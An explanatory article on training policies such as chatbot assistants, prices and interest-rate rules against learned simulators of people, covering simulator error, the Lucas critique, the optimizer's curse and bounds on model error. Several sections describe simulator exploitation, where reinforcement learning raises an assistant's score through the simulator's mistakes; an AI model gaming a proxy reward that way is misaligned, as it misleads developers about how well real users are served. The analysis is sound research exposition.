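# Optimizing policies against learned simulators of people: why they fail with real people, and which simulators hold up

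## What does it mean to optimize a policy against a simulated human?

A learned human simulator is a model that has been fitted to data about people and produces the responses a person might give. Engineers and economists use such models to test a policy before applying it to real people. A policy here is any rule for choosing what to do in each situation, such as a chatbot's trained behaviour, a price schedule or a tax law. Optimizing a policy against a simulator means repeatedly changing it to raise its simulated score, then releasing the version that scored best. The score only measures how the policy does with simulated people. Real people may respond differently, either because the model was wrong about them from the start or because they change their behaviour once the policy is introduced.

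### From recorded conversations to a trained assistant

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, took a chatbot through every stage of the process. They started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. After they removed duplicates, non-English conversations and prompts that many users had pasted in, about 301,000 conversations remained. To build the simulator, they trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to write the user's half of the dialogue. Given the conversation so far and a short summary of the user's goal, the model learned to assign high probability to the real user's next message, or to an end-of-conversation marker where the user had left.

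The policy, a smaller language model with 3 billion parameters, then trained against the simulator in the role of assistant. Each practice conversation opened with a real WildChat message. The assistant answered, the simulator wrote the user's reply, and the two alternated for up to five rounds, enough to cover 91% of the real conversations. Two other language models read the transcript and scored it from 0 to 10. These judges could see the summary of the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out from the messages. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make responses like those in high-scoring conversations more likely, and the cycle repeated until the average score levelled off. People took part only after this training, when 283 of them talked with pairs of assistants for at least five turns and picked the better reply at every turn.

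Developers train on simulated people first because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, every trial would otherwise take up a user's time. Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from dealing with half-trained models. In commerce, a shop that experiments with live prices also loses money on its bad guesses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts that expense with the millions of trial runs that researchers with a simulator can generate at almost no cost. But a usable simulator isn't always available. Rawat describes a pricing project at the Chinese online marketplace Tmall whose designers concluded that no accurate simulator existed for their problem, so they went directly from historical records to field experiments of 15 to 30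 days.

### One problem for chatbots and central banks

Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define a policy as a function that takes the history of a system and returns the next action. In slightly simplified form, they state the task of choosing one like this:

Choose π to maximize the expected sum of the rewards R(Xₜ, Uₜ), where Uₜ = π(Xₜ, Xₜ₋₁, …) and Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Uₜ, Wₜ).

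Xₜ is the situation at time t, Uₜ is the policy's action, and Wₜ is random variation. The function f turns one situation into the next and describes what reinforcement learning researchers call the environment. For a robot arm, f is determined by physics, but for a chatbot it is determined mostly by a person, which is why Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's transition function. Replacing the person with a simulator makes the simulator the policy's environment and leaves the form of the problem unchanged.

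The same lines also describe a central bank if X holds inflation and output, U is the interest rate, and R rewards stability. Rawat reports that the economists Hinterlang and Taenzer fitted a neural network to US quarterly data from 1987 to 2007, then used reinforcement learning to train an interest-rate rule inside it. Their linear rule cut the bank's loss by more than 35% compared with standard rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve actually set. Like the chatbot's training scores, that figure was measured inside the model.

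Reinforcement learning and economics share mathematics, but their researchers tend to evaluate policies differently. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers compute a policy's expected reward and usually hold the environment fixed. Economists ask how people will respond to the change of rule. Holding the environment fixed is often harmless. Hardt and Recht observe that estimating a model and then acting as if it were true is optimal or close to it in a surprising number of settings. But their examples include a flying vehicle and a machine that wears out, whose dynamics don't change when an engineer rewrites the controller.

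The data have a policy behind them too. WildChat's users were writing to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so the behaviour of those two models is the logging policy, the policy in force while the records accumulated. Its influence is easiest to see in the formula by which Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation:

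P(conversation) = ∏ₜ P_user(uₜ₊₁ | cₜ) × P_assistant(aₜ₊₁ | cₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here cₜ is the conversation up to turn t, uₜ₊₁ is the user's next message and aₜ₊₁ is the assistant's reply to it. Training against a fixed simulator changes only the assistant's factor. But each new reply becomes part of cₜ₊₁, so as the assistant changes, it leads the simulator into conversations unlike any in the logs. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator may then write things no user would, and that training can raise the score through those mistakes (simulator exploitation). As a partial check, they fitted a second simulator to other conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and reserved it for testing.

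### Clones, role-players and models with goals

The simulator that Suh and colleagues fitted to WildChat is a behavioural clone, which means it imitates recorded responses without modelling why people gave them. The summary of the user's goal specifies the subject of the conversation, such as turning a website into a PDF, but not how much effort the user will put in or what result they would accept.

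Designers of assistants more often use a role-playing simulator, a general language model instructed to act as a user but not trained on real users' responses for that purpose. Suh and colleagues built some of these for comparison and instructed them to stay brief and make occasional mistakes. They took the wording from *CollabLLM* (2025), an earlier project that trained an assistant on simulated collaboration and then measured a 17.6% rise in satisfaction in a study with 201 people. Role-playing simulators are easy to build because they need no human records. Their best-known weakness is that they are too polite and cooperative. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced a language model trained to write as the user, warns that this can make assistants look better than they are.

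Economists can instead use a structural model, which represents people's goals, beliefs and constraints and recomputes their behaviour for each policy. For example, a clone fitted to bus ticket records reproduces the trips that people made at the old fares. A structural model would use estimates of what riders earn, what an hour is worth to them and whether they own a car to compute their choices at a fare nobody has yet charged. The two approaches overlap. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) shows that one component of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, the network that predicts an expert's move from the board position, is equivalent to a first step in estimating structural models. AlphaGo's builders used this imitation as the starting point for a stronger player, while economists go on to infer the goals behind the choices.

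### Simulated behaviour and simulated judgement

The WildChat experiment split the human role between a simulator, which wrote the user's next message, and judges, which scored how well the conversation had served the user. Those scores became the reward. One model can do both jobs. Naous and colleagues trained simulators that privately rate the assistant from 1 to 5 before writing each message, which removed the need for separate judges and cut the computation for a training run by more than half.

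These ratings are less grounded in data than the messages are, because people seldom say what they think of an answer. Naous and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 user turns from WildChat, and it marked 14% of them as criticism and 1.3% as praise. Their simulators learned how to rate the remaining neutral turns, and the exact rating for every turn, from Gemini's inference about what the user was thinking.

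Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users behave separately from how they rate an AI agent. They had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks with an agent and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and their ratings were too high. GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher than people's by 18% of the rating scale. Among the sixteen simulators in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's but had the communication style furthest from theirs. The benchmark's own rule-based reward, which checks whether the customer database ends in the right state, was largely unrelated to the quality that people perceived.

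Search engines provide a cleaner case, in which a simulator judged results competently but did not search as real users do. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, used a simulator to decide which retrieved passages were relevant. Its judgments ranked search systems much as official assessments from the US standards institute NIST did, with rank correlations of 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 on three yearly test collections (1 is perfect agreement). But the simulated user's messages averaged 37.5 words, against 12.8 for real users, and on turns where real users found nothing relevant, the simulated user found something 57% of the time. Telling the model to be terse removed only part of the resulting overestimate.

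### Splitting the shortfall in two

Let J(π,H) be the value of policy π when people behave as H, where H covers both how people respond in each situation and how they judge the result. Write Ĥ for the simulator (including any separate judge), H0 for people's behaviour under the logging policy, and Hπ for their behaviour under the new policy. The designer sees J(π,Ĥ) and eventually gets J(π,Hπ). The shortfall between them divides as follows:

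J(π,Ĥ) − J(π,Hπ) = [J(π,Ĥ) − J(π,H0)] + [J(π,H0) − J(π,Hπ)]

The first bracket is simulator error, the error in the simulator's estimate of the policy's value for people as they were when the data were collected. The second is behavioural response, the value lost because people change under the new policy. Economists call the warning about that change the Lucas critique, and *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) applies it to lockdown rules.

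As an invented example, suppose the old assistant answered at once and the new one asks several questions first. The value is the number of conversations in 100 that give users what they came for. The new assistant scores 80 on the simulator. Real people used to the old assistant are less patient than the simulated users, and with them it scores 68. A month later, regular users have come to rely on the questions, open with careless one-line requests and give up more often, and the score is 60. The shortfall is 20 points, of which 12 are simulator error and 8 are behavioural response. If people reading the simulated transcripts would have counted only 75 successes, 5 of the 12 points come from the simulator's faulty judgement of success and the other 7 from its faulty behaviour.

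Either bracketed term can be negative. If regular users had learned to put the details in their opening message, success might have climbed from 68 to 80. The shortfall would then have been zero, and the simulator would have seemed accurate even though it was wrong about people by 12 points.

H0 already includes the different replies people write when they get different answers. Behavioural response begins when people come to expect something else from the policy and so respond differently to the same answer. J(π,H0) is therefore observable only in the first days after a launch, if at all. When a government announces a tax a year ahead, people may adjust before it takes effect, so J(π,H0) may never be observable.

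Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, similarly divide a predictive model's error into its error under current conditions and the change in error caused by deploying it. They call their equation a tautology. The equation above is also a tautology, because it adds and subtracts J(π,H0) and would hold for any numbers, so only the sizes of the bracketed terms are of interest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also conclude that a platform can improve its results either by learning what people are like or by steering them towards behaviour that suits its objectives. A behavioural response that raises J is therefore good for people only if J measures something they care about.

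The line between simulator error and behavioural response depends on what the simulator contains. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner work with a "distribution map", which assigns to each model a designer might deploy the data that would arise under it. A simulator built this way would take the policy as an input and predict what people come to believe about it and how they then act. If its output is Ĥπ, the shortfall becomes the single term J(π,Ĥπ) − J(π,Hπ), and a wrong forecast of how people adapt counts as simulator error. Structural models aim to make such predictions but may not succeed. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) treats the map as inevitably misspecified, for instance because the modeller is wrong about people's aims or costs. According to *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023), highly misspecified models can lead to poor decisions.

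For clones and role-players, which contain no such forecast, the two brackets require different evidence. The designer can use held-out records to test a simulator against H0, at least in the situations that the logging policy produced, but those records include nobody who has lived under π.

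## Why can an accurate model of past behaviour mislead about a new policy?

A hypothetical shop sells 100 units of a product in an ordinary week at a price of 10. Each unit costs the shop 5, so it earns 500. Now and then it cuts the price to 8 for a single week without warning, and in those weeks it sells 180 units and earns 540. The owner fits a behavioural clone to the till records to predict units sold from the week's price. The clone correctly predicts 180 sales for every discount week on record. The owner then uses it to choose a permanent price. The predicted profit is higher at 8, at 540 a week, so the owner makes the discount permanent. The shop then sells 120 units a week and earns 360.

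Of the 80 extra buyers in a discount week, 60 would otherwise have bought a little later at full price. The other 20 bought only because of the discount. Nobody needs to buy early when the price is always 8, so the shop keeps its 100 regular sales and gains 20.

In the weeks after each discount, the shop sold 60 fewer units in total at a margin of 5, so a discount that raised profit by 40 in its own week lowered it by 300 later. If the clone had taken recent prices as an input, it could have learned about that dip. But suppose the owner announces the permanent discount on the morning it starts. Customers have no more of the product at home than they had before earlier discounts, and the price is the same 8. The only difference is that they expect the price to stay at 8, so the shop sells 120 units that week instead of 180. The clone couldn't have learned this from the old records, because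 in them a price of 8 was always soon followed by a price of 10. If the owner announces nothing, the shop sells 180 units in the first week, and a one-week trial seems to confirm the clone's prediction.

### Parameters that depend on the policy

Economists know this problem from Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, who directed the argument at the large statistical models of national economies that governments and central banks were using to compare policies. In simplified form, such a model is an equation for how the economy moves from one period to the next:

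yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of policy variables (such as tax rates), ε is a random shock, and θ is a list of parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a policy, an economist puts a hypothetical path of x into the equation, keeps θ fixed, and calculates the resulting path of y.

The trouble is that θ summarizes the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on what they expect. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine this year wants to know what the tax rules will be next year. Suppose policy follows a rule xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ), where λ is the set of numbers that define the rule and η is a random disturbance. People who understand the rule will take λ into account when they decide, and so the parameters become a function of it:

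yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

A new λ changes both the path of the policy variables and how people respond to them. A simulation that keeps the old θ includes only the change in path. In the shop, λ sets how long a price of 8 will last, and θ(λ) is the number of units sold at that price, which is 180 if the discount lasts a week and 120 if it is permanent.

Lucas compared the true structure of the economy before and after a change of policy, and made clear that he was not writing about estimation error. His argument therefore concerns behavioural response, which can be large even if the simulator reproduces H0 perfectly.

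For the same reason, he did not accept good forecasts as a defence. He attributed the models' short-term accuracy to forecasters' habits of re-estimating their equations, making little use of data from before 1947, and shifting an equation's intercept whenever its recent errors ran in one direction. These habits let a model follow parameters that drift slowly, but they don't help predict how the parameters will change under a rule that nobody has tried.

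His example of an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment, shows how large the effect can be. Economists had earlier estimated the effects of tax changes as if every change were permanent. Lucas instead supposed that the credit switches on and off at random, with probabilities that firms know, and calculated how much more capital they want when it comes on. He assumed a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. A credit that comes often and never lasts has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. If it stays off for five years on average and on for one, its effect is about 4.5 times as large as a permanent credit's. Firms hurry to buy before the credit disappears, as the shop's customers did with the discount. But the economists predicted too small a response because they applied a model of permanent changes to a temporary one, whereas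 the shop's clone predicted too large a response because it had seen only temporary changes.

### The Phillips curve, step by step

The best-known application concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The major models of the time implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas described a small model economy in which the data show this trade-off, but a policy that relies on it fails.

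Producers in this economy see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When the price of bread rises more than a baker expected, demand for bread may have gone up, in which case it pays to bake more. Or all prices may be rising, including everything the baker buys, in which case it doesn't. The baker can't tell which, and so attributes a fraction φ of the surprise to bread. The best choice of fraction is φ = τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level and σ² how much the general level varies around what people expected. Over the whole economy the changes specific to one product cancel out, which leaves

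output − trend = φb × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where b measures how strongly producers respond when they think their own product has become more valuable.

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Let φb be 0.5, and let inflation vary around 2%, which is what everyone expects. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend, and in a year with none it is 1% below. An economist who plots these years finds the line

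output − trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and the line will go on forecasting well for as long as policy stays the same. The central bank reads from it that 6% inflation puts output 2% above trend, and it raises inflation to 6% for good. In the first year the forecast comes true, because producers expected 2% and the surprise is 4 points. Once they expect 6%, there is no surprise and output returns to trend. The slope of the line is still 0.5, but the intercept has moved from −1 to −3, because expected inflation had been part of it all along.

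The new policy can also change the slope. If τ² and σ² start out equal and the policy triples σ², φ falls from a half to a quarter. Producers can then learn less about their own product from a price surprise, so they respond half as much.

Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't solve the problem. Lucas showed that when inflation is persistent, an equation with lags still yields an apparent long-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which can't be used to predict the effects of a policy of sustained inflation. He also observed that estimated Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the curve's later shift.

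### Who said it first, and when it doesn't matter

Lucas claimed little originality and credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman. The econometricians Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had also raised the problem, in 1938 and 1944. Haavelmo compared it to testing a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can learn exactly how the speed depends on the throttle without knowing anything about the engine, but that knowledge is useless once something in the engine changes.

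Jacob Marschak added in 1953 that how much one needs to know depends on the decision. A monopolist whose tax rate will stay the same can choose an output from past records of output and after-tax profit. If the tax is about to change to an untried level, the monopolist needs to know about demand and costs separately. By this standard, the shop's clone is a good tool for deciding how much stock to order before the next surprise discount. Leonid Hurwicz argued in 1962 that the weaker a model's assumptions, the smaller the class of changes under which it stays valid. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) takes this argument as a starting point.

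### How people change under a new policy

The discount and Phillips curve examples both depend on expectations, but people also change their behaviour for other reasons. Different kinds of behavioural response appear at different times and in different data, so a designer who wants to detect one must know which kind to look for.

A new policy can change what people immediately gain or risk by an action. Suppose a shop has had a guard at the door for years, and its records show almost no theft on busy days or quiet ones. A model fitted to those records has no basis for predicting more theft when the guard is gone. Thieves can respond without forecasting anything, because they can see that the door is unguarded. This differs from a change in expectations, where the immediate gains and risks stay the same but people act differently because of what they think will happen next.

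How fast either change arrives depends on how fast people learn. Lucas thought that if policymakers change course without announcing a pattern, people notice only gradually and may at first mistake the change for noise. He saw little chance of predicting behaviour during that period. He saw some hope of forecasting the response if the government announces a rule and people understand it, so he concluded that policymakers who want such forecasts must tell citizens what rule they will follow. When people learn slowly, a trial of a few weeks can miss most of the behavioural response.

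Some people game the policy by changing whatever it uses to classify them. Say the shop also sells online, and its records show that customers who abandon a full basket seldom come back at full price, so it starts sending them vouchers. Regular customers find out and begin to abandon baskets on purpose to get one. An abandoned basket is then no longer as reliable a sign that someone found the price too high.

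A policy can also change who takes part. A permanent price of 8 may bring in bargain hunters from other shops, changing the average customer even if no individual changes. At a margin of 3, the shop needs 167 sales to match its old profit of 500, so 47 new buyers a week would make the discount pay after all. An experiment on existing customers would not include these buyers. Similarly, the WildChat logs contain only people who had already chosen to use a chatbot.

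### Looking for the effect in economic data

Economists have tested the critique mainly on monetary policy, so their results provide evidence mostly about expectations and learning, and very little about gaming or participation. They usually find a date when policy changed and check whether the parameters of an estimated equation changed with it.

For a long time, researchers found little empirical evidence for the Lucas critique. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded what evidence each one presented. Almost none showed that the critique applied in real data. Many studies had found evidence against it using tests of "super exogeneity", which check whether a relation stays constant when the process that generates the policy variables changes. Ericsson and Irons illustrated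 the method with UK money demand and also found evidence against the critique.

In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999; journal version 2003), Estrella and Fuhrer tested whether backward-looking and forward-looking economic models stay stable when policy changes. Their backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from past values, without accounting for what people expect. The forward-looking models came from theories of households and firms that plan ahead, and economists had built such models to keep working when policy changed. The US data ran from 1966 to 1997, which includes October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it operated. For each model, Estrella and Fuhrer compared a version whose parameters could change in 1979 with one whose parameters had to stay the same.

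The backward-looking model passed the test for constant parameters. If its parameters had been constant, a difference as large as the one in the data would arise by chance about 35% of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model the probability was far below one in a trillion, and for a version with more flexible error terms it was 0.15%. This comparison somewhat favours the backward-looking model. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, it failed too, with a probability of about 2%. The simplest forward-looking model was also a poor one, since even before 1979 its predictions of inflation were negatively correlated with actual inflation. Its failure shows that adding goals and expectations to a model doesn't make it policy-invariant if the added parts are wrong.

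Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, the working-paper version of a 2005 article, explained how an equation could appear stable even if the Federal Reserve had changed its behaviour. Rudebusch simulated an economy in which people look ahead, so that the Lucas critique holds by construction, and changed its interest-rate rule by about as much as economists estimate the Federal Reserve's rule changed. A backward-looking model fitted to the simulated data still appeared stable, because the rule changes were fairly small and the fitted parameters were not very sensitive to them. In a simpler theoretical example with extremely forward-looking people, the coefficient on past output varied considerably, by 0.28 across three policy rules, and by 0.42 when output was twice as sensitive to interest rates.

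Defenders of the critique reply that the tests are too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also worked with an artificial economy and found that, in samples as small as economists usually have, the super exogeneity test can't detect the changes the critique predicts. Rudebusch objects that this type of artificial economy reproduces real fluctuations poorly, and that Lindé tested very simple equations of little current interest. But if a test is weak, failing to detect a change is not good evidence that nothing changed.

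*The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) identifies a more specific fault in standard tests, which assume that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after a policy change. In the paper's simulated economy, a central bank that responds weakly to inflation, as many economists believe the Federal Reserve did in the 1970s, allows larger swings in inflation and output. Switching to a stronger response both shrinks the errors and changes the parameters, and a test that ignores the smaller errors tends to miss the change in parameters. When Lubik and Surico allowed for the change in error size, they found instability in both the simulated data and actual US data. Their result considerably weakens the earlier findings of stability. It doesn't show how much less accurate forecasts would have been with the old parameters, and Rudebusch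 notes that a change can be statistically significant without mattering much economically, or the reverse.

In *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, a history of the debate, Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue that the Lucas critique did harm because Lucas and his allies stretched a valid warning into the claim that nobody can estimate the effects of a policy that itself reacts to the economy. Engineers routinely estimate systems with such feedback. In their account, the overstatement kept economists from using engineers' methods of control for about two decades, until the success of the Taylor rule, a 1993 formula for setting interest rates from inflation and output.

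Both sides can cite the original paper. Lucas wrote that simulations with the existing models could in principle provide no useful information about alternative policies, which is hard to reconcile with equations that held up fairly well through 1979. But he also expected economists to be able to assess stable, well-understood rules. And as Estrella and Fuhrer point out, a model that remained accurate through past policy changes may still fail under a new kind of change.

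### Small changes, large changes and lasting changes

A designer will want to know how far a policy can move before people notice. Leeper and Zha worked this out for an economy in which the central bank follows one of two rules. People can't see which rule is in force, so they infer it from money supply growth, updating their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A policy action then has a direct effect, calculated with beliefs held fixed. It also has an additional effect, which is the subject of the Lucas critique, if it leads people to think that the rule has changed.

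In their main simulation the two rules imply money growth of about 3% and 13% a year, and people start out 98% sure that the first is in force. Leeper and Zha compared two expansions of the same total size:

| Expansion | What people come to believe | Effect of changed beliefs on output after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for 48 months | Their confidence in the 3% rule sinks to 4% | Lowers it by almost 4%, which cancels the direct stimulus |
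| Eight standard deviations a month for 4 months, then nothing | They soon decide the rule has changed, then change their minds back | Almost none |

A small, lasting change can therefore make a model's forecasts less accurate than a large, brief one can. Halving the monthly size of the long expansion removed most of the additional effect. Bringing the two rules closer together, to 6.4% and 9.4%, also removed most of it, and those values are roughly what US data suggest. The long expansion then raised prices by 19% and output by 4%, and beliefs barely changed.

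Real central banks don't know what people believe, so Leeper and Zha proposed a warning sign that forecasters can calculate by dividing the direct effect of a planned action by the standard deviation of policy's normal effects. A result near 2 or higher in absolute value means the action is unusual under the current rule and may make people reconsider what they believe. A plan to hold the US interest rate at 8.2% for four years from September 1990 scored −7.1 for output, so the model's forecast for that plan deserves little trust. A plan to raise the rate by about three-quarters of a point over four months scored only −0.7 for output and −1.5 for prices. In the model, this "modest" plan still made a recession in 1991 53% likely, compared with 27% on the path the Federal Reserve actually followed.

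The measure can mislead if people were already unsure of the current rule, and it needs records in which the policy varied. It also applies beyond reduced-form models. Harrison (2014) argues that economists should apply the same check to simulated announcements about future interest rates in models with rational expectations, since those models usually assume a single rule too.

Changes to a shop's prices or a chatbot's behaviour tend to be lasting, and a model of past behaviour is less reliable for lasting changes than for brief ones because lasting changes do more to alter what people expect. Customers learn less about future prices when a shop charges 6 for one surprise week than when it charges 9.50 from now on. When a company releases a retrained assistant, the new behaviour recurs in every conversation, so regular users soon learn to expect it.

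Optimization makes modest changes even less likely, because it searches for the best score and nothing keeps it near past policy. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) computes the best eight-quarter path for the US interest rate from the start of 2006, using a model estimated on earlier data. In one version, the central bank surprises the public anew each quarter, and people keep expecting the old rule. The best path in that version required large surprises quarter after quarter, and it is hard to believe that the public would keep being surprised.

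Kitagawa and Martinalli also computed a policy for the case where the bank announces its interest-rate path in advance. They drew on 2023 work by McKay and Wolf and by Barnichon and Mesters, which showed that for a large class of linear models, forecasts can withstand the Lucas critique if the data show how the economy responds to several distinct kinds of policy shock, including news about future policy. The shop would need records of weeks when it had told customers the next week's price. The advice can change completely depending on whether people know the plan. When Kitagawa and Martinalli treated their estimates as exact, the recommended interest rates were much higher than the actual ones if the policy came as a surprise. If the bank announced the policy, the recommended path had a different shape and the opposite sign.

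## How does optimization find and exploit a simulator's errors?

If people kept responding to every situation as they did in the records, the Lucas critique wouldn't apply and the whole shortfall would be simulator error. That error can be large even before any optimization. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, varying only who played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% of those with three leading commercial models. With two small open models, its success rate was about 15 and 16 points lower than with real people.

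An error of 20 points need not do any harm. If a simulator overrates every policy by the same 20 points, the policy that scores best on the simulator is still the best one for people. Write e(π) for the simulator error of policy π, so that

J(π,Ĥ) = J(π,H0) + e(π)

Optimization raises the total on the left, no matter which term on the right increases. The danger therefore depends on how much e(π) varies between policies and how easily changing the policy can increase it.

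### Choosing the luckiest policy

A simulator that is right on average about every policy will still tend to overrate the policy it scores highest. Suppose a designer compares 100 assistants, each of which would satisfy 60 of every 100 real users, and estimates each one's satisfaction rate from 500 simulated conversations. Chance alone gives these estimates a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winning assistant appears to satisfy between 65 and 66 users in 100 but satisfies only 60 after release.

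Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their table, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and 1.54 for ten. It grows more slowly after that, reaching only about 3.2 for 1,000 options.

The options don't have to be equally good. Let V be the true value of an option and V̂ its estimate, let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

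V̂(w) − V(w) ≥ V̂(w) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b)

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as w, and the second holds because w has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero over many repetitions, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

The designer is disappointed but loses nothing by the choice when all the options are equal. The same random errors can also lead to the wrong choice when the options differ. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the designer picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.54 standard deviations. The original article gave 0.22 for this case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation program. The corrected figures show that the overestimate shrinks much more slowly than they first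 reported as the options move apart.

Running four times as many simulated conversations would halve the chance variation between runs. But the simulator's parameters also depend on which people happened to be in the records, and running more conversations would not reduce the errors this causes.

Reinforcement learning tries far more than 100 versions of a policy, but most are small changes to the one before, so the simulator's errors about them are similar. Smith and Winkler explain why similar errors lead to less overestimation of the chosen option. Suppose two options are equally good, and each one's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the designer picks an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, that chance falls to 50%, and the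 chosen option's estimate is right on average.

Simulators predict familiar policies better than unfamiliar ones, which the independent case with equal noise leaves out. Imagine 50 cautious assistants that resemble the old one and truly satisfy 70 users in 100, and 50 unusual assistants that satisfy only 66. The simulator's scores have a standard error of 1 point for the cautious assistants and 4 points for the unusual ones. On average, the highest score is about 72 among the cautious assistants and about 75 among the unusual ones. The designer will therefore usually choose an unusual assistant and satisfy 4 fewer users in 100, even though the simulator's scores are unbiased for both groups.

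### Leaving familiar ground

The errors in the last example were random. In practice, optimization can steer a policy towards the simulator's errors, because the policy's actions determine which situations come up. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes how this can happen with a helicopter. An engineer fits a model of its flight to recordings of an expert pilot, who stays close to the intended path. The recordings contain little data away from that path, and in some places there the model will predict much better results than the helicopter would really get. A policy optimized for predicted results then heads for those places.

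A chatbot's designer can have the same problem. Suppose hardly any assistant in the logs asked five questions in a row. The clone then had almost no examples of users in that position, and it may keep giving patient, informative answers because it was trained on conversations in which people did reply. Each extra question improves the final answer in simulation, though a real user would have closed the window after the third.

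The risk accumulates over a conversation. If each turn has a 1% chance of leading to a situation unlike those in the records, the chance that this has happened by turn 20 is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If training leads the policy to a style of conversation that raises the chance per turn to 5%, the chance by turn 20 rises to 64%.

Once a conversation drifts away from the kind of data the simulator was trained on, it may not return, because each unreliable message shapes the ones after it. Suppose the chance of drifting away is 1% per turn and the conversation never returns. A 10-turn conversation then spends about half a turn, on average, outside the familiar data, and a 20-turn conversation spends about two turns there, nearly four times as much.

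A standard bound has the same shape. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proved that

J(π,H0) ≥ J(π,Ĥ) − [ 2γr(εₘ + 2επ)/(1 − γ)² + 4rεπ/(1 − γ) ]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of turns that count. The largest possible reward per turn is r. The simulator's error εₘ is the gap between its predictions and reality in the situations that the logging policy produced. The distance επ is the largest gap between what the new policy and the logging policy would do in any situation. Both gaps use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

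The theorem assumes that the environment is fixed, that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that εₘ and επ hold at every turn. With rewards between 0 and 1, an εₘ of 0.01 and an unchanged policy, the total reward could be overestimated by up to 1.8 out of a maximum of 10 for an effective horizon of 10 turns, and by up to 7.6 out of 20 for 20 turns. If the new policy also differs from the old one by 0.05, the bound for 20 turns rises to almost 88, which is more than the total reward available, so it gives no useful guarantee.

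Janner and colleagues consider the bound too pessimistic because it assumes that nothing the simulator learned carries over to new policies. They trained a simulator on one policy's data, continued to optimize the policy, and measured the simulator's error on each new version without retraining it. The error increased as the policy moved further from the original, but more slowly when the simulator had been trained on more data.

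A low average error gives little assurance if optimization steers the policy toward the situations the simulator gets wrong. Ross and Bagnell's bound includes the ratio of how often the new policy meets a situation to how often that situation appears in the data. If a situation makes up one record in a thousand and the new policy spends a fifth of its time there, the ratio is 200. Being entirely wrong about that situation would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the simulator's error rate over the records. They show that the bound is tight, meaning that in some cases the loss is exactly as large as the bound allows.

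*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this growth with length, which theorists had long thought inherent to cloning, came from the way earlier work had analysed it. The paper studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which rewards a model for giving high probability to what the person did. If the total reward has a fixed range and the model can represent the true behaviour, the number of recorded examples needed doesn't grow with the length of the task. The WildChat clone was trained in essentially this way, and the judges' scores also had a fixed range.

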